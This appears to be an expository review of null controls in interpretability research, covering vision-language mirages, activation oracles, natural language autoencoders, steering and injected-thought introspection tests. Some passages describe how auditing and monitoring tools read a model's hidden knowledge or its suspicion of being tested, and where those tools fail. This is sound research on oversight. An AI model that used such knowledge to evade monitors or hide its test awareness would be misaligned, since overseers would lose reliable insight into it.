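Asadi and colleagues first ran the control without telling the models that the image was missing. In a second version, they told the models that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. GPT-5.1 had no image in either version, but its accuracy was lower in the second on all three benchmarks tested. On a benchmark of college-level questions, its accuracy fell in 23 subject categories, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 2.

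Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess relies on obvious clues in the question, whereas a model that answers as if it had an image also uses subtler patterns learned from similar questions. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which supports this explanation. But they did not examine the models' activations, and the guessing prompt also asked for a reason, so the prompts differed in more than one way.

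Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't require the image by telling a model to guess without it. If being told to guess lowers accuracy, they will miss some of these questions. Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image and without being told to guess. This left 240 MicroVQA questions, and GPT-5.1 answered 15.4% of them correctly when given the images.

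That is below the 20% expected from guessing, apparently because the filter removes questions that a model got right by luck and keeps those whose wording misled all three models. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the filtered accuracy only to compare the models used in the filtering.

### Looking for mirages when the image is present

A high mirage score does not show that a model ignores images when it has them. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that the models ignored images in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They labelled a reply to a real image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it could not answer or was uncertain without the image.

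The researchers paired differently labeled paraphrases of the same question about the same image, because differences in wording might reveal the label. On radiology questions, linear probes then predicted the label with 75% accuracy for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance was 50%. A classifier given only the text of the replies reached 62% and 59%. On two other benchmarks, the probes beat this text baseline by 1 to 12 percentage points.

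Another kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 97% and 96% on the radiology questions. This result may be partly circular, because the label depends on whether the two replies are similar. The researchers averaged activations over the words of the replies, so similar replies should produce small differences anyway.

The labels are also only a proxy, because a model that answers "no pneumonia" both with and without an X-ray may still have used the X-ray when it was there.

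Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the wording of the question alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that does not exist. To measure how much the wording helps, they compared the log probability of the right answer after the real question and after a null prompt, "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the log probability was 1.20 higher with the real question on the college-level benchmark but 0.41 lower on the radiology one. The radiology mirages are therefore harder to explain by wording, but there is no direct evidence that the model forms an internal representation of an image.

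### Training models to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers an explanation of why ordinary training permits mirages. Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image, and let *H* be the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The lowest possible training loss is *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) for a model that uses the image and *H*(*A* | *Q*) for one that ignores it. The difference,

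*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the question alone leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty and the image reduces this to 0.2, training rewards the use of the image by only 0.1 bits. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in them teaches a model to decline.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) added such examples. They paired each training question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. The model had to answer when given the proper image and decline otherwise. The table shows the effect of different training sets on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first three numeric columns give the share of replies judged to be mirages, and the last gives the share of proper images that the model wrongly declined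 to discuss.

| Training examples | Blank (%) | Wrong image, same kind (%) | Wrong image, different kind (%) | Proper image declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Proper images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Proper and blank images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| All four kinds | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

The model trained on proper and blank images learned to recognise blanks, so it would pass any test that used only blank images. Yet it produced mirages for more than nine in ten mismatched images. A mismatched image is therefore a necessary second control, and it resembles a mistake that hospitals could make.

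The full method first trains the connection between the image encoder and the language model to match questions with their images, then trains on all four kinds of example. Over four training runs, it reduced mirages on new test questions from 73.9% to 0.4% for blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for wrong images of the same kind. The share of proper images that the model declined rose from 2.6% to 14.8%, ranging from 3.5% to 25% across runs. A check against human labels suggests that the automated judge overestimated mirage rates, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

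Across ten models, the method reduced the combined mirage rate for all three kinds of invalid image from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training a model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images did not have this effect. The training examples had to include invalid images, though randomly chosen wrong images worked about as well as carefully matched ones.

### Activation oracles with little or nothing to read

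Activation oracles, which are copies of a model fine-tuned to answer questions about its activations, raise the same problem. According to Anthropic, they are trained to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, answer yes/no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after the point where an activation was recorded.

Oracles did well on several tests with known answers. In one, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle had to name the word. On three of four such auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method. But Anthropic warned that an oracle might infer things the model had not. A model might represent several facts about a user without representing that the user is Irish, and the oracle could infer this from those facts. In the worst case, the oracle might just output a plausible guess.

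In March 2026, researchers tested the released oracles for two Qwen3 models on tasks that a plausible guess would not solve. They gave one model arithmetic problems, allowed no written reasoning, and asked the oracle to predict the answer from the model's activations. The oracle kept producing the numbers 10 and 12 for every problem, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers did not check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, so the activations may still have had some influence.

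Another test kept the words the same and changed what came before them. One version of a problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only the floor area. The oracle received only the activations from neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning in both versions. Asked whether information was missing, it gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and never correctly identified what was missing.

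This result is strong evidence against the oracle only if the activations at those phrases reflected the missing information. Otherwise, the oracle had nothing to detect. A probe that could distinguish the two versions from the same activations would have been a useful positive control.

When the researchers asked the oracle about topics that Qwen3 tends to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it already had this knowledge, and the fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship. Its answers were therefore poor evidence of what the original model was withholding at that moment.

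One positive control succeeded. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to the model's activations, the oracle detected a change before another language model could find any difference in the generated text. The oracle can therefore read some information from activations, even if many of its answers don't depend on that information.

### Text inversion and the text-only baseline

An oracle can also answer correctly by text inversion, which means reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that. More than half of the training examples for the released oracles involve predicting nearby words, so the oracles are heavily trained in this kind of reconstruction. The usual control is a text-only baseline, in which an ordinary language model receives the text instead of the activations and answers the same questions. If the baseline does as well as the oracle,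 the test cannot show that the oracle reveals anything beyond the text.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, applied this baseline to two older kinds of verbalizer. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbalizer given activations and the ordinary model given the text both answered 64% correctly. With Ministral 8B, the verbalizer answered 61% correctly and the ordinary model 68%. An untrained verbalizer, which inserts a single activation into a prompt, did worse than the text baseline on both models.

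To test whether text inversion could explain such scores, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct texts from activations. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from these reconstructions. It got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for the trained verbalizer, and 76% of the questions about athletes' sports, compared with 84%. The activations therefore contained enough of the text to answer most of these questions, although this does not prove that the verbalizer answered them by recovering the text.

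A verbalizer can also add facts of its own. Li and colleagues trained a model on the favourite foods and sports of invented people. A verbalizer that had not been trained on these facts got none of them right when asked to read them from the model's activations.

They then reversed the setup, so that the verbalizer had been trained on facts about the invented people and the model under study had not. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, because the facts could not have been in the activations. The two methods scored between 12% and 50%, depending on the question. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but even those options came from the verbalizer's own training.

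### The developers' reply

*Building Better Activation Oracles*, which one of the original developers co-wrote, attributes part of the poor performance to how the answers were scored. On many yes/no questions, the oracle outputs "No" whatever the activations, but the probability it gives to "Yes" still varies. On a test for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with a user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83. This is the same problem as a deception probe with a misplaced zero point. Scoring doesn't fully explain the earlier results, though, because the March tests also measured AUROC for sycophancy, and it was only 0.60.

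The amount of information supplied also matters. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. A text-only baseline given the full text scored slightly below 2.10.

The new oracles are trained on better questions. A language model splits a piece of written reasoning in two and asks questions about the second part that are hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. The oracles also receive activations from five layers, at greater strength. Together with training on the model's own reasoning, these changes raised the average score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new oracles did considerably better on one test that again supplies the same words from different contexts.

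False details remain frequent. One way to reduce them is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of cases with an answer. It would not help with the arithmetic problems, because an oracle that always gives the same wrong number would pass the agreement test.

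The developers also briefly tried training a model on the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle, though they do not consider this early run strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle could still show what a particular activation contains, but it would offer no advantage as a monitor when the text is available.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder explains activations without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation **h** into a text *z*, and the reconstructor turns *z* back into an activation **ĥ**. Training minimises the average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖², so the verbalizer learns to write texts from which the reconstructor can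 recover the activation.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Both copies therefore first learn from summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

To measure success, the developers divide the reconstruction error by the error from always predicting the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. A score of 0 means the explanation is no more useful than this average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

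The explanations still contain confabulations, which are plausible but false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report false claims about the text at a "substantial rate". The rate stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved, so a better reconstruction score is not evidence of fewer false claims.

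They advise users to look for themes instead of details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because both kinds of claim were more often true. They also argue that an oracle can base a guess on the question it is asked, whereas an autoencoder receives no question. The lack of a question removes one source of false answers, but the verbalizer can still add its own knowledge.

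### What mismatched activations reveal

Activations from the same layer tend to resemble one another, so a reconstruction can look accurate even if the explanation says little about the particular input. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, estimates this chance level by comparing reconstructions with activations from other inputs. The corrected score is

(cos(**ĥ**, **h**) − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

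where *c* is the average cosine similarity to mismatched activations. For example, a similarity of 0.9 looks impressive, but if mismatched pairs average 0.6, the corrected score is 0.75.

A released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.84 after this correction, so its explanations do carry information about particular activations. Dingeto then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general topic rather than the details.

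The 2% figure is a lower bound, because in a positive control the method detected a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true figure would be about 7%.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates an explanation's ability to identify the activation it describes from its ability to help a reader tell true claims about that activation from false ones. Denamganaï scored each candidate explanation by turning it back into an activation and measuring how similar the result was to the real one. For 40 conversations, the correct explanation scored higher than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons.

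The other candidates were copies of the correct explanation with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these copies in only 60.2% of comparisons. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that could be no better than the 50% expected by chance. A mismatched explanation is therefore too easy a control for anyone who wants to rely on individual claims.

Denamganaï's test relies on the original explanation being true. Since these explanations often contain false details, some comparisons may have compared two false claims, which would move the result towards 50%. The test also covered only one released autoencoder, and only claims that a reader could check against the conversation.

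### Claims that the text cannot settle

Users of these tools mostly want to learn things the text does not show, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check such claims directly, so they compared situations where the suspicion should be common with ones where it should be rare. They generated explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if any explanation mentioned a test.

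Two of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions were positive, and both were conversations about designing tests. The developers took this 4% as an approximate noise level. More than 5% of transcripts were positive in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model had never mentioned being tested. However, two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 14%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence.

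The rate also changed as expected when the researchers varied the conditions. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered away from it. More realistic test prompts tended to lower it. These results support using the rate to compare situations, but not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

Dingeto proposes making some claims checkable by training the model under study instead of the verbalizer. While the model trains, small linear predictors learn to read chosen facts from its activations. Their errors count towards the model's training loss, so it learns to keep those facts readable. With a small language model, Pythia-160M, trained this way, a new verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly 44 to 46% of the time, compared with almost never for a control model.

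The extra training helped more when a separate probe was used to check explanations. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. When Dingeto edited explanations to make false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still reached 0.95, and the control probe fell to 0.51. The method only protects facts selected before training, so it cannot verify the unexpected claims that make free-form explanations useful.

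## Steering tested with random vectors, no injection and unrelated questions

A model's reports about its own activations are easier to check when a researcher has put something there on purpose. Steering does this by adding a vector **v**, scaled by a strength α, to an activation **h**:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Almost any large vector will change what a model writes, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't show that the meaning of **v** caused it.

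Suppose researchers add a "dog" vector to a language model and ask whether it notices an injected thought. In 30% of trials, the model says that it does and that the thought is about dogs. Four null conditions test other explanations of this hypothetical result.

| Null condition | In the example | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No injection (α = 0) | The same question with nothing added | The model gives this answer by chance anyway |
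| Random **v** of equal length | A meaningless vector and the same question | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect |
| Real **v**, unrelated question | "Can humans breathe underwater?" | The vector pushes every answer towards "yes" |
| Real **v**, content-free prompt | An empty prompt | The vector makes the model mention dogs whatever the prompt |

The last condition matters because a steered model tends to talk about dogs whatever the question. If it also mentions them after an empty prompt, the word "dog" in its answer may have nothing to do with the question. Published studies seem to use this condition rarely, perhaps because content-free prompts are often less neutral than they look. A few use a request for the first word that comes to mind.

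When the researchers inject a random vector, a model that answers "yes" is right, because something was injected. The random vector is therefore a null condition for naming a concept, but not for noticing a disturbance.

### Matching the strength of a random vector

Researchers usually give the random vector the same length as the real steering vector. But a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two vectors of equal length can disturb it by very different amounts.

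Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure the disturbance by the KL divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the next token before and after steering. It is zero if steering changes nothing. For small α, the average divergence κ is approximately

κ ≈ ½ α² **v**ᵀF**v**

The matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. For example, if **v**ᵀF**v** is 4 for the real vector and 0.04 for a random one of the same length, the real vector causes 100 times the divergence, and the random vector would have to be ten times as long to match it. The effect on a behaviour score *s* is about α**v**ᵀ∇*s*. When κ is equal, a larger effect therefore means that **v** is better aligned with the behaviour, not just that it disturbs the model more.

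Luo and colleagues measured κ on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour and scaled every vector to have about the same κ. They then took a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and compared it with 320 random vectors of each of three kinds. The real vector had an average effect of 4.23.

| Kind of random vector | Effect that 5% of vectors exceed | Vectors that beat the real one | Share with a cosine similarity to the real one of at least 0.5 (%) |
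|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 2.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Real prompt pairs with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3 |

Random vectors were the easiest control to outperform. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the steering vector, so we can learn little from it about other meaningful directions.

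The random-sign vectors have the opposite problem. Luo and colleagues built them in the same way as Noël's control for evaluation awareness, by giving each difference **d**ᵢ between paired prompts a random sign. This should cancel the meaning, but all four vectors that beat the real one had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. More prompt pairs do not solve this. With *n* pairs, the part of the vector along the real direction and the vector's total length both shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so their ratio stays the same. If **u** is a vector of length 1 in the real direction, the typical size of the cosine similarity is about

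A = rms(**d**ᵢ·**u**) / rms(‖**d**ᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. Here A was 0.61, and the measured value was 0.58. Noël's directions may have scored highly partly for this reason.

The real vector's average effect passed the test against the first two kinds of random vector. Its p-value against the random-sign vectors was 0.016, too high for the strict threshold of 0.01. This could mean the effect is not specific to sycophancy, or that these random vectors were too similar to the real one. A separate test of the vector's weakest effects on individual questions failed against all three kinds.

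Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, directly compared matching by length with matching by divergence, using edits to dictionary features instead of random vectors. The edits transferred a few grammatical features from one sentence to another, which could make the model give "are" a higher probability than "is". The reference edit used feature coefficients from the dictionary's own encoder. A second edit used coefficients from a different calculation, and the researchers rescaled it to match the reference.

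In Llama 3.1 8B, the reference edit made the model prefer the other verb in 175 of 304 new cases. When the second edit had the same total length as the reference, it missed 11 of these changes and added one in another case. When it instead had the same KL divergence, it agreed with the reference in every case. Whether an edit appears to work can therefore depend on how its strength is matched.

Part of this agreement is built in, because Zhang and colleagues matched the divergence using each test case's own output, including the probabilities of the two verbs. On 24 cases about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token came closest to the reference, with an average difference in effect of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching divergence and 0.085 for matching total length. No measure of strength was best throughout, so it is safer to report a comparison under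 more than one.

The number of random vectors matters too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used only one random direction as a control for steering an OLMo model. Steering with that direction lowered the score under study by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The real vector had much larger effects, but another random direction might have behaved differently. Luo and colleagues found that even 100 random vectors per kind were too few for their test. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.03 after correcting for three comparisons, so no result could have met the threshold of 0.01.

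### Asking Claude about injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked them whether they detected one and what it was about. To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words.

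A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported detecting an injected concept before mentioning that concept, and then identified it correctly. The report had to come first because a steered model might otherwise write about the injected concept, such as bread, and infer the injection from its own words. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials.

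Without an injection, the production models produced no false detections in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some variants trained to refuse less did produce false detections. Injecting concept vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", so a general shift towards "yes" does not explain the result in Claude Opus 4.1.

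Claude detected no random vectors until they were four times as long as the concept vectors, and at that length it detected 9 out of 100. Reversed concept vectors (−**v**) worked about as well as the originals when they were twice the usual length. The words Claude named for random and reversed vectors followed no clear pattern. Claude can apparently detect some injections that have no recognisable content.

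The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested the model had recognised the concept.

### A shift towards "yes" in a small model

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that a shift towards "yes" explained all the apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a vector at one sentence of the prompt and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. They compared the logits of "YES" and "NO", the scores the model converts into probabilities.

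Without an injection, "NO" led "YES" by 3.96. The strongest injection into the first layer raised "YES" by 3.19 relative to "NO". If any rise above the usual level counts as a detection, the model was right in 97.3% of these trials. But the same injection raised "YES" by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.01 logits. The difference matters more, because the correlation would also be almost perfect if the detection question always shifted twice as much as the other kind.

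The same model did much better on tasks where a preference for "yes" could not help. When a vector affected one of ten sentences, the model identified the right one in up to 88% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. It also picked the more strongly affected of two sentences in up to 83% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when vectors were injected into later layers.

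*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a random-vector control to a similar task. Three models had to name which of ten tokens had received a vector, or answer "none". Average accuracy on injected trials was between 44% and 66% with concept vectors, but below the 10% chance level with random vectors of the same length. This comparison favours the concept vectors, because the researchers had tuned the layer and strength to those vectors and kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials.

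Accuracy in the trials without injection also depended on how the prompt labelled the tokens. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in 97% of these trials when the labels were letters in order, but in only 13% when they were digits in random order. A low false-positive rate with one prompt may therefore not carry over to another.

### Unrelated questions that are too easy

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a vector during the first exchange of a conversation, keeping the text of that exchange fixed. They removed the vector before asking the model about it, so the model could detect the injection only from the information it had stored about that exchange.

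With a simple prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. On questions with obvious answers, the probability shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Questions with obvious answers are a weak control when the measure is probability. Adding 3 to the logit difference raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 95%, but raises a 0.1% chance to only 2%. Questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test because the chance of "yes" starts near 50%. It shifted by at most 8 percentage points on these questions, which is good evidence against a large general shift towards "yes".

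Answers to four confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they shifted more than answers to the introspection question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that injections may interact with the model's uncertainty, which could explain part of its apparent detection of them.

Over 16 prompts, random noise of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" on the introspection question by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. With one prompt, the noise shifted the probability by 10.9 points, so a test with only that prompt would have greatly overstated the effect of random vectors.

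In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) made the unrelated questions harder by copying the format of the introspection prompt. For example, they told a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow on half of the trials, then asked whether this was happening. Steering had almost no effect on the answers to most of their ordinary factual questions. But at one setting, the steered model answered "yes" to the cow question in 16.3% of coherent replies, and claimed to feel that it had hands in 29%.

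They also asked the steered model whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, which it had no evidence about. At many layers, it said "yes" as often as when asked about itself. These questions meet the epidemiologists' condition of shared bias better than a question about breathing underwater, because they have the same unusual format as the question about the model itself, and that format may encourage a "yes". At some layers, the model still reported its own injections more often than it said "yes" to any of these controls.

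### Detection without knowing the content

When the Qwen3 model in this experiment claimed a detection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases. When asked to name a word without steering, it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then defaults to a typical word.

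A test that stopped the steering at the end of the prompt supports this. Detection rates hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the vector was added to a middle or late layer. Mentioning the concept seems to depend partly on the vector still pushing the model towards the word as it writes.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report opposing evidence. After the steering was turned off, their model had to choose the injected concept from a numbered list in random order, so making a word such as "bread" more likely would not produce the right number. Readings from a late layer carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of the vector can persist and influence the answer without the model recognising them as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept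 this limit.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of the prompt on Gemma 3 27B and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Three versions, including one close to Lindsey's original, produced no false positives in either model. Both models gave false positives when asked only whether they noticed anything unusual, or when injections were described as strong associations. Gemma also confabulated when the exchange was presented as a story or as a conversation between Alice and Bob. Each version therefore needs its own trials without injection.

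Macar and colleagues also found evidence against a simple shift towards "yes". If a vector pushed the model towards "yes" along a single direction, its reverse should push the model away. They took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts and steered with the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and with the reverse of that difference. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection in both cases.

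In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a content-free prompt. They gave Gemma 3 27B a plain grey image, injected a concept and asked about injected thoughts. The model named the exact concept in 31.3% of trials. When they kept the same injection but asked for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept in 3.3%. Steering alone therefore does not explain most of the correct answers.

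The grey image was not fully neutral, because in 22.7% of trials the model reported the injected concept as an object in the picture. It was also too easy a test for false alarms. Without any injection, another model, InternVL3.5-8B, reported no injected thought on the grey image but reported one on all 150 pictures of objects, often naming an association such as "ripe" for a picture of an apple. Trials without injection should therefore use the same kinds of image as trials with injection.

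### Why the results differ

The table puts the experiments side by side. Each used a different combination of model and measure.

| Study | Model | Measure | Without injection | Result with a vector and another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Written reply | 0 of 100 detections | No increase in "yes" |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference in logits | "NO" ahead by 3.96 | Same shift as on the detection question |
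| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Probability of "yes" | 0.8% with the best document | Near zero on obvious questions, up to 25.8 points on confusing ones |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B | Written reply, coherent ones only | 0 of 30 detections | "Yes" to the cow question in 16.3% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Written reply in fixed fields | 3 of 972 detections | No "yes" to 100 false statements |

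Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since the clearest shift towards "yes" appeared in one of the smallest models. It does not explain all of it, because Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which named the concept less often when asked about thoughts than under steering alone.

Training after the initial text-prediction stage seems to matter more. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, which lacks this later training, produced claims of detection in about 40% of trials with or without an injection. In an OLMo model, Macar and colleagues found that the two kinds of trial became distinguishable only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

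The same prompt can improve one model's results and worsen another's. The document that helped the Qwen model raised false positives in Llama 3.3 70B to 97% and lowered Llama's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An experiment with only one prompt could therefore find strong introspection in one model and none in the other, and a different prompt could reverse that result.

The strength of the injections may also differ. Hahami and colleagues used vectors of the same few lengths at every layer. In Gemma 3 27B, the natural length of a concept vector grows about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41. If Llama 3.1 8B behaves similarly, some of the later injections in their yes/no test may have been too weak to detect.

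None of these null conditions can show whether a model detects a change to its activations or only that something is unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite a further control by Singh and colleagues, who compared injections with matched changes to the input text. Models that seemed to detect injections could not reliably distinguish them from the text changes. The models may be detecting any anomaly, but text changes also alter the activations, so the models may only be misidentifying the source of the change.

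### Ablating 200 features

Random controls can also mislead when the effect is large and reliable. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* looked for dictionary features that could make a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model better at answering questions about people and things it knows and declining the rest. The best single feature distinguished known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it did not change when the model declined.

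Vicentino then ablated 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary. Ablation is a form of steering in which the added vector cancels the features' contribution. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than for random sets of 200 features, which looked like strong evidence of control over the model's caution.

Another language model then checked whether the answers were correct. For known names, the ablation had raised the share of wrong answers from 62% to 77% and lowered the share of correct answers from 8% to 0%. It made the model invent more answers and did not help it judge what it knew. The comparison with random sets could not show this, because it tested only whether the choice of features mattered, not whether the change was an improvement.

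Randomly chosen features may also be less active than the selected ones. Only a few features of a sparse dictionary are active on any token, so 200 features drawn from the whole dictionary would mostly be inactive, and ablating them would change very little. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) drew its random features from the active ones, which is a much stricter control. The effect rose steadily with steering strength in 51.8% of cases for the selected features and 46.6% for the random active ones. An effect that rises with steering strength is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the right features.

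*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) also tried to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by steering with dictionary features. Using the 50 to 300 most promising features did not improve accuracy or calibration and often made both worse.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends checking for such damage by steering the model on tasks where it already scores at least 95%. If its performance collapses, the vector is probably forcing particular answers instead of improving the model's reasoning. The model in Vicentino's study answered only 8% of the questions about known names correctly before the ablation, so easier questions would have shown more clearly how much knowledge the ablation disrupted.

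## Baseline inputs in attribution

Some attribution methods include a null input in their calculation, so it affects every score they produce. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, integrated gradients.

The method repairs a weakness of the plain gradient, which measures how much the output F changes when one part of the input changes slightly. Suppose F rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would have been 0 without *x*. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline **x**′ to the input **x**. The points on the path are **x**′ + α(**x** − **x**′), with α rising from 0 to 1, and the score for part *i* of the input is

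IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂*xᵢ* (**x**′ + α(**x** − **x**′)) dα

In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the rest, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. To see why, let *g*(α) be the output at point α on the path. By the chain rule, the slope of *g* is the sum over all parts of (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) ∂F/∂*xᵢ*. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives *g*(1) − *g*(0), and integrating the sum gives the scores, so

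Σ IG*ᵢ* = F(**x**) − F(**x**′)

Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct value, which is the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. They recommend checking that the two match approximately. This check can detect a poor approximation but not a poor baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

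### A two-pixel example

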